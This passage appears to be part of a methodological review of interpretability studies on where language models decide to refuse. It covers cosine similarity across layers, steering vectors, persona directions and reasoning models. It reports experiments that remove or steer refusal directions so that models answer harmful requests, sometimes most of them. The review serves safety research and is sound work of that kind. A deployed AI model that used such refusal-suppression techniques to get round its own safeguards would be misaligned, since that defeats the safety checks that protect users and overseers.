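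The two studies may disagree because they took activations from different token positions. Most directions in the risk-taking study come from the last token of the prompt, but one is computed from activations averaged over the model's replies, and it keeps a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 between layers 14 to 16 apart. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged over replies. Averaging over many tokens could cancel much of what each layer adds at a single token, so the direction would change less from layer to layer, though neither study tested this.

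A few large coordinates could also produce high cosines across layers. If one coordinate dominates both vectors, their cosine will be close to 1 or −1, depending only on whether that coordinate has the same sign in both. In Gemma-3 4B, a different pair of hint directions, from layers 15 and 33, has a cosine of −0.84, which Nguyen and colleagues do not explain. Recalculating the cosines without the largest coordinates would test whether those coordinates are responsible.

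Comparing directions at a common layer avoids the problem. Nguyen and colleagues built directions for four kinds of hint from templated replies at one middle layer, and the average cosines between these directions were 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. In the two smaller models, directions from separately chosen layers had shown no consistent alignment. But the common-layer directions were also built from templated replies, so the layer may not account for the whole difference.

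#### Averaging over layers

If a direction stays nearly the same across layers, averaging its vectors from those layers gives a less noisy estimate, and researchers can compare two concepts with a single cosine. If the direction rotates, the average doesn't represent any one layer well. For example, the average of eight perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$ with each of them. Researchers then get a better comparison by computing the cosine between the two concepts within each layer and averaging the results.

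The risk-taking study takes the second approach and attributes the eightfold difference between the two results to rotation, but rotation alone wouldn't produce such a gap. Suppose the unit vectors for two concepts have a cosine of $c$ at each of $n$ layers, while vectors from different layers are perpendicular. The dot product of the two averages is $c/n$ and each average has a squared length of $1/n$, so their cosine is still $c$. However, the study averages absolute values, which may account for part of the difference. Cosines of 0.1 at one layer and −0.1 at another average to 0.1 in absolute value, but they cancel when the vectors are averaged first.

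Either kind of average hides differences between middle and late layers. A study of late-layer concentration should therefore plot each layer, or average only within separate ranges of layers.

A heatmap of one concept across layers can also make the direction look steadier than it is. Researchers usually compute the direction at every layer from the same prompts, and the sampling error persists in the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share much of their error. Computing one layer's direction from half of the prompts and the other layer's from the other half removes this effect. The diagonal of the heatmap then shows each layer's reliability instead of 1, and dividing every other value by the square root of the product of the two layers' reliabilities corrects for noise.

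### Controls for a plot by layer

A rise, fall or peak in a plot of cosine similarity by layer is evidence about the model only if it survives these controls:

1. Compute both directions at the same layer and token position, with the same method. Give each direction its own harmless prompts, matched to its topic.
2. Measure reliability at every layer by splitting the prompts by topic or template, and plot the corrected cosines beside the original ones. If the reliabilities are low, the corrected values will be very uncertain and can even exceed 1.
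3. Shuffle the labels of the prompts many times and recompute the whole curve, which gives a chance range for each layer. Shuffling the labels of finished directions is a much weaker test. The risk-taking study had only 21 ways to divide seven directions into its two groups, so its p-value could not fall below 0.048.
4. Repeat the calculation with every coordinate rescaled to the same spread, and again without the few largest coordinates.
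5. Repeat it with directions from a classifier.
6. Include a direction for a superficial property, such as the length of the prompt. In all four models of the risk-taking study, a direction from instructions to take maximum risks was more similar to one from instructions to turn over many cards than to another direction for taking risks.
7. Plot the length of each difference of means relative to the size of the activations, to show whether a stable direction is still growing.
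8. Resample the prompts and record where the curve peaks each time. Neighbouring layers share sampling errors, so error bars at each layer can't show whether the position of the peak is reliable. If it moves between the middle and late layers from sample to sample, the data don't support a claim about depth.

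## What changing a direction at one layer shows about where the response is decided

Even if a curve of cosine similarity passes all these controls, it describes only the directions, so we also need interventions to find where the response is decided. Intervening at every layer takes many runs, so it would help if the cosine between two directions predicted how adding one affects the behaviour the other represents.

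### Cosine similarity as a predictor of effects

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. They computed one vector for refusal and others for possible user traits, such as being selfish or law-abiding. Each vector was the difference between activations at the answers "Yes" and "No" to questions about the trait. At layer 13, the average cosine between a user vector and the refusal vector was 0.59, and user vectors with higher cosines tended to have larger effects. The selfish-user vector had a cosine of 0.88, and subtracting it made the model answer about 52% of disguised harmful requests, up from 39%.

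However, if a higher cosine with the refusal vector meant a larger effect, subtracting the refusal vector itself should have had the largest, since its cosine with itself is 1. Subtracting it raised the share only to about 42%. The cosines also partly reflect the format of the questions. Vectors for which "Yes" meant having the trait were similar to one another regardless of the trait. Up to layer 7, even the vectors for refusing and complying had a very high cosine, although they should point in opposite directions.

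In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the strength of each vector and recorded how often the model gave harmful replies. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The five correlations are strong, but they come from the type of prompt that showed the clearest effects. They may also rest on few vectors, since the p-value for Qwen 3B implies only about nine.

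Li and colleagues then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction and added what was left. Averaged over three types of prompt, the effect shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. It should have disappeared if the removed component had caused all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of each vector overlaps with other refusal directions, or that later layers rebuild the missing component.

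A good predictor can therefore be a minor cause. Suppose that two perpendicular unit vectors, $r$ and $s$, both promote refusal, and that adding a vector $v$ has the effect

$$v \cdot r + 4\,(v \cdot s).$$

If all the vectors have the same length and each has equal components along $r$ and $s$, the effect is $5\,(v \cdot r)$, so the cosine with $r$ predicts it perfectly. But removing the component along $r$ reduces the effect by only 20%.

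Itai and colleagues compared directions' cosines with their effects for three reasons for not answering: missing knowledge, ambiguity and human values. Their most effective directions in Qwen3-4B came from layers 17 to 20. The cosine was 0.19 between the missing-knowledge and human-values directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and human values. All three cosines are more than four standard deviations above chance, even though the paired directions come from up to three layers apart, which probably lowers the cosines.

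These values partly match the effects of subtracting each direction. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model decline fewer questions about things it couldn't know, but barely changed its responses to harmful requests. Subtracting the human-values direction also changed its responses to questions about things it couldn't know. In one example, the model named an invented actress for a character who doesn't exist, where it had expressed uncertainty before the subtraction.

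Cosine similarity is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't explain why some effects go only one way. The human-values direction changed responses to ambiguous questions, but the ambiguity direction didn't change responses to harmful requests. The model declined every harmful request before the intervention. If it did so by a wide margin, a small shift towards answering would have had no visible effect.

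Two vectors can also have similar effects when the cosine between them is low. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) studied how an instruction in the prompt, such as one to flatter the user, changes a model's activations. They trained two sets of vectors, each at all layers of Llama-3.2-3B together, to reproduce these changes without the instruction. One set was applied with the same strength at every token, and the other with a strength that varied between tokens. From the early middle layers on, both sets reproduced the instructed activations well, but the cosines between their vectors at the same layer were low.

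This is possible because the residual stream sums the vectors added at each layer. If one method adds $(1, 0)$ at one layer and $(0, 1)$ at the next, and another adds them in reverse order, their vectors are perpendicular at both layers but have the same sum. The result is less relevant to interventions at one layer, because the vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained for a single layer were more similar to one another. But even at one layer, the 11 refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* had nearly identical effects at high strength, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal directions can influence each other in later layers. Cosine similarity gives a reasonable first guess about an intervention's effect, but the effect still has to be tested by experiment.

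### Necessity, sufficiency and restoration

Interventions can also mislead researchers about where the response is decided. Suppose layer 10 of a 32-layer model writes a harm signal $x$ to the residual stream. Layer 20 reads $x$ and, if $x$ is strong enough, writes a refusal signal $y$. Layer 30 reads $y$ and makes the reply begin with an apology. In this model, the response is decided at layer 20. The table shows how the model responds when a researcher changes one signal just after a given layer.

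| Intervention | Layers 1–9 | Layers 10–19 | Layers 20–29 | Layers 30–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out $x$ on a harmful prompt | refuses | **answers** | refuses | refuses |
| Project out $y$ on a harmful prompt | refuses | refuses | **answers** | refuses |
| Add $x$ on a harmless prompt | **refuses** | **refuses** | answers | answers |
| Add $y$ on a harmless prompt | **refuses** | **refuses** | **refuses** | answers |

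If projecting out a direction at layer $k$ stops a refusal (the test of necessity), some later layer depends on that direction, but the result doesn't show which layer wrote it or which one uses it. In the example, projecting out $x$ works equally well at layers 12 and 19. Its failure before layer 10 shows that $x$ isn't there yet, and its failure after layer 19 shows that no later layer depends on it. In a real model, a failure could also mean that another component produces the refusal when the direction is missing.

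If adding a direction at layer $k$ makes the model refuse a harmless request (the test of sufficiency), the response was not yet fixed at that layer. The result doesn't show that the model normally uses this signal, or that it would have written it by layer $k$. Adding $y$ works at layer 1, although the model wouldn't write it until layer 20. The last layer where an addition works is therefore better evidence of when the model uses a signal than the first.

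A restoration test disrupts the normal response and then tries to repair it with a second intervention. If the repair works at layer $k$, the second intervention gave the remaining layers what they were missing or removed what was blocking them, but this doesn't show that layer $k$ normally decides the response. If a researcher projects out $x$ after layer 12, adding $y$ can restore the refusal as late as layer 29. The layers where a repair works also depend on where the researcher disrupted the response.

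To locate layer 20 in the example, a researcher has to test both signals and find the depth where changing $x$ stops affecting the response and changing $y$ starts to affect it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found only the first half of this pattern. Its harm direction lost most of its effect by layer 14 of 19, but adding the direction that distinguished refusals from compliant replies rarely produced a refusal.

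### A compliant persona that suppresses refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li computed a compliant-persona direction from instructions to share information fully and contrasting instructions to withhold it. They added this direction at layer 20 of both Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers). They then tried to restore refusals by projecting out the persona direction or by adding a refusal direction.

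The table gives the results on 313 harmful requests. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase near the start. Otherwise, it counts as harmful if either of two classifiers flags it.

| Persona added at layer 20, and | Llama: refused | Llama: harmful | Llama: neither | Qwen: refused | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no persona, no other change) | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
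| no other change | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| persona projected out at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% | 40.9% | 31.0% |
| persona projected out at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 6.4% | 26.5% |
| persona projected out at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| persona projected out at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% | 27.8% | 33.9% |
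| random direction projected out at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% | 30.4% | 37.4% |
| refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% | 66.1% | 10.9% |
| refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% | 70.0% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| refusal added at layer 14, persona projected out at layer 22 | 31.9% | 61.3% | 6.7% | 69.3% | 23.3% | 7.3% |

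Zhong and Li describe the replies in the "neither" columns as typically incoherent or off-topic. That can't be the whole explanation, because about a quarter of Qwen's replies fall into this group without any intervention. Some are probably refusals in unusual words. Both models also stayed coherent on 50 harmless questions with the persona added, so the intervention didn't make them incoherent in general.

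#### A small cosine with a large effect

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona can't suppress refusal simply by cancelling the refusal direction, because the persona direction's cosine with refusal is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But cosine similarity ignores length, and they added the persona vector at three times a reference length $R$. Its component against refusal was $3 \times 0.18 = 0.54$ times $R$ in Llama and 0.84 times $R$ in Qwen. Whether that is enough to cancel a refusal depends on how far apart refused and answered prompts lie along the refusal direction.

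Removing this component from the persona vector before adding it would settle the question. When Li and colleagues did this with other vectors, most of the effect remained, so direct cancellation may well explain only a small part of the effect here too. The cosine also did not predict which model would lose more refusals. Qwen's persona direction opposed refusal more strongly than Llama's, but adding the persona vector removed about half of Qwen's refusals and nearly all of Llama's.

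The large effect is less surprising given how Zhong and Li built the direction. Several of the instructions to withhold information explicitly told the model to refuse, so the direction contrasts complying with refusing as well as one persona with another.

#### Whether late layers gate refusal

Zhong and Li think that earlier layers form the refusal signal and that the persona determines in the late layers whether the model expresses it. Their main evidence is that projecting out the persona direction restored refusals at layers 20 and 22, but had a much weaker effect at layer 24 and none at layer 18.

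The results at layers 18 and 20 follow from the design, because the projection at layer 20 came immediately after the addition and undid it, while the one at layer 18 came too early to do so. The results at later layers are more informative. In Llama, projecting out the persona recovered 88% of the lost refusals at layer 22 and 50% at layer 24. In Qwen, it recovered all of them at layer 22 but only 17% at layer 24. Much of the persona's influence had therefore passed into other directions within four layers. Projecting out a random direction at layer 22 had almost no effect, so the recovery there depended on removing the persona direction.

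The experiment doesn't show that a persona normally acts late, because a vector added at layer 20 can affect earlier layers only through the words the model has already written. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected a persona that suppresses refusal at layer 10. Adding the vector at several depths would be a fairer test.

Adding the refusal direction at layer 22 restored many refusals, but adding it at layer 14 did not. This is separate evidence for a gate, since we'd expect this result if the persona blocked a signal from earlier layers. However, the addition at layer 14 didn't behave like a refusal signal. With the persona projected out at layer 22, adding refusal at layer 14 reduced Llama's refusals from 85.9% to 31.9%. The "harmful" label is also doubtful for replies produced with the layer-14 addition. One classifier flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, but another model,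 which rated harmful information from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01.

Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on projecting out the persona. The late additions still show that the response could change at layer 22, a relative depth of 0.69 in Llama and 0.79 in Qwen. Some of this change may be only in wording. After refusal was restored at layers 22 and 24 in Llama, at least 29% of all replies contained a stock refusal phrase, but the classifier still rated them unsafe.

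### Why the most effective layer can mislead

Changing a direction at a late layer may barely affect the response because few layers remain to act on the change, even if the response is still undecided at that layer. After an early change, more layers remain that could cancel it.

These two effects can produce a peak even if every layer does the same thing. Suppose that $n$ layers remain after the intervention. Each one uses 10% of whatever potential effect the earlier ones left unused, so the used share is $1 - 0.9^n$. Each layer also cancels 5% of the change, leaving a fraction $0.95^n$. If the final effect is the product

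$$(1 - 0.9^n) \times 0.95^n,$$

then in a 32-layer model it is 0.23 for a change at layer 4, 0.39 at layer 21 and 0.17 at layer 30. Layer 21 is the most effective place to intervene, although it has no special role.

Heyman and Vandeputte found evidence that later layers do compensate. They added one vector at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B and compared the resulting activations with those produced by an instruction. At first, the modified activations were less similar to the instructed ones than the unmodified activations were, but in later layers they were more similar. By layer 26, the change was also starting to concentrate on the tokens that the instruction affects most. Later layers can therefore reshape an unnatural change as well as cancel it. Prakash and colleagues' backup features may be another form of compensation.

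Researchers must also choose how strong to make the change at each layer. Itai and colleagues used vectors of the same length at every layer. Relative to the activations, the change was therefore large in the early layers, where it often made the text incoherent, and small in the late ones. In contrast, Khindkar and Povarova found that additions at late layers made the text incoherent at lower strengths than additions near the middle. Either problem can leave the early or late layers out of the comparison.

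Running the same test on unrelated behaviours helps show whether a peak is specific to refusal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that layer 13 of Llama 2 13B and its chat version also worked well for steering other behaviours and for reading facts from activations, so a peak there is weak evidence about refusal in particular. But a peak shared across behaviours need not be an artefact. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much an instruction changes the activations at each layer. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had chosen for steering was either the last one where the instruction made a large new contribution or the one after it. The best layer for an intervention may therefore be one where the relevant information has already arrived.

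Experiments that skip layers have a different problem, which is that the result depends on how successes are counted. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested that safeguards act late, partly because of a test in which they passed activations from one layer straight to the last while the model wrote its first token. With the best single layer, the model answered 40% of the disguised harmful requests, barely more than its usual 39%. Their higher figure of 55% counts a request as answered if the model answered it from any of 13 layers, so it also reflects having 13 chances to succeed.

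#### Locating a signal and changing it

A layer where restoring normal activations brings back the correct answer is not necessarily a good place to change what the model says. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) gives evidence of this for facts. It used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the normal activations at one layer and measures how much of the correct answer returns. It compared these results with how well editing the model's weights at each layer changed the fact. After accounting for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in editing success.

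Later studies also found a gap between the layer where a signal is easiest to read and the layer where changing it most affects the response. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, changing the signal was most effective at layer 17 for harmful requests and layer 19 for missing knowledge, while separation peaked four layers later in both cases. Jiang found the same order in pretrained models. The exact gap is uncertain because Itai and colleagues used the same vector length at every layer, which may have shifted the most effective layers earlier. Both results still count against assuming that the response is decided at the layer where the signal is most readable.

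### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and it could settle on its response at any point in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether such models settle on refusing before the chain of thought begins. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), then compared the spread of scores across all 25 answers to a prompt with the spread among answers that followed the same chain of thought.

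Fixing the reasoning substantially reduced the spread in all four models, and in GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. When a prompt sometimes leads to a refusal and sometimes to an answer, the response can't have been determined before the reasoning starts. The test is less informative about prompts that always led to the same response, because the response might have been determined before the reasoning, or the reasoning might have led to the same conclusion each time.

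Yamaguchi and colleagues tested when the outcome is decided, using 32 prompts selected because their outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought. They kept the first sentence of the chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. The first sentence often settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

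Small differences in the opening sentence could greatly change how far the model complied. For one prompt about identity theft, the Llama model's average compliance score was 0.98 when it began by treating the request as its own question and 0.00 when it began by saying that someone else was asking. The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model trained on the same teacher's reasoning. Even if the late layers mainly choose words, in these cases those words affect the response, because the opening becomes part of the input from which the model generates its answer.

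Yang and colleagues' *Beyond a Single Direction* separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the activations in the same Llama model. Without intervention, the model refused all 100 harmful test prompts. The table shows how often it complied under different conditions, with each kind of steering applied at its most effective layer.

| Steering against refusal | Chain of thought | Complied |
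|---|---|---|
| Yes | original | 39% |
| Yes | none | 70% |
| Yes | written during steering | 94% |
| No | written during earlier steering | 48% |

The original reasoning made the model harder to steer, while reasoning written during steering changed many responses even after the steering stopped. If steering and the new reasoning acted independently, together they would change about $1 - 0.61 \times 0.52 = 68\%$ of responses. They actually changed 94%, which suggests that they reinforce each other, as signals that add up to a threshold would. These results come from only one model. The 70% figure is also harder to interpret than the others, because removing the model's reasoning altogether puts it in an unusual situation.

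The results of projecting out a refusal direction are also harder to interpret in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in chat models without reasoning. It also typically reduced scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so some of the change in responses could come from general damage to the model.

Itai and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched on and off, and their interventions had nearly the same effects, with average correlations of 0.94 and 0.93 for the two measures of declining. Reasoning therefore seems to make little difference. But with reasoning on, the model wrote new reasoning during each intervention, as it did in the condition where Yang and colleagues reached 94%, so the intervention could have worked through the activations, the written reasoning or both. In one example,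 adding the ambiguity direction made the model use its reasoning to point out the ambiguity and then ask for clarification.

Researchers need to vary the token position as well as the layer to find where a reasoning model's response is determined. They could add a direction at one layer only while the model generates the first sentence of its reasoning. Repeating this for later sentences and other layers would show how late in the reasoning a change at each layer can still affect the answer.
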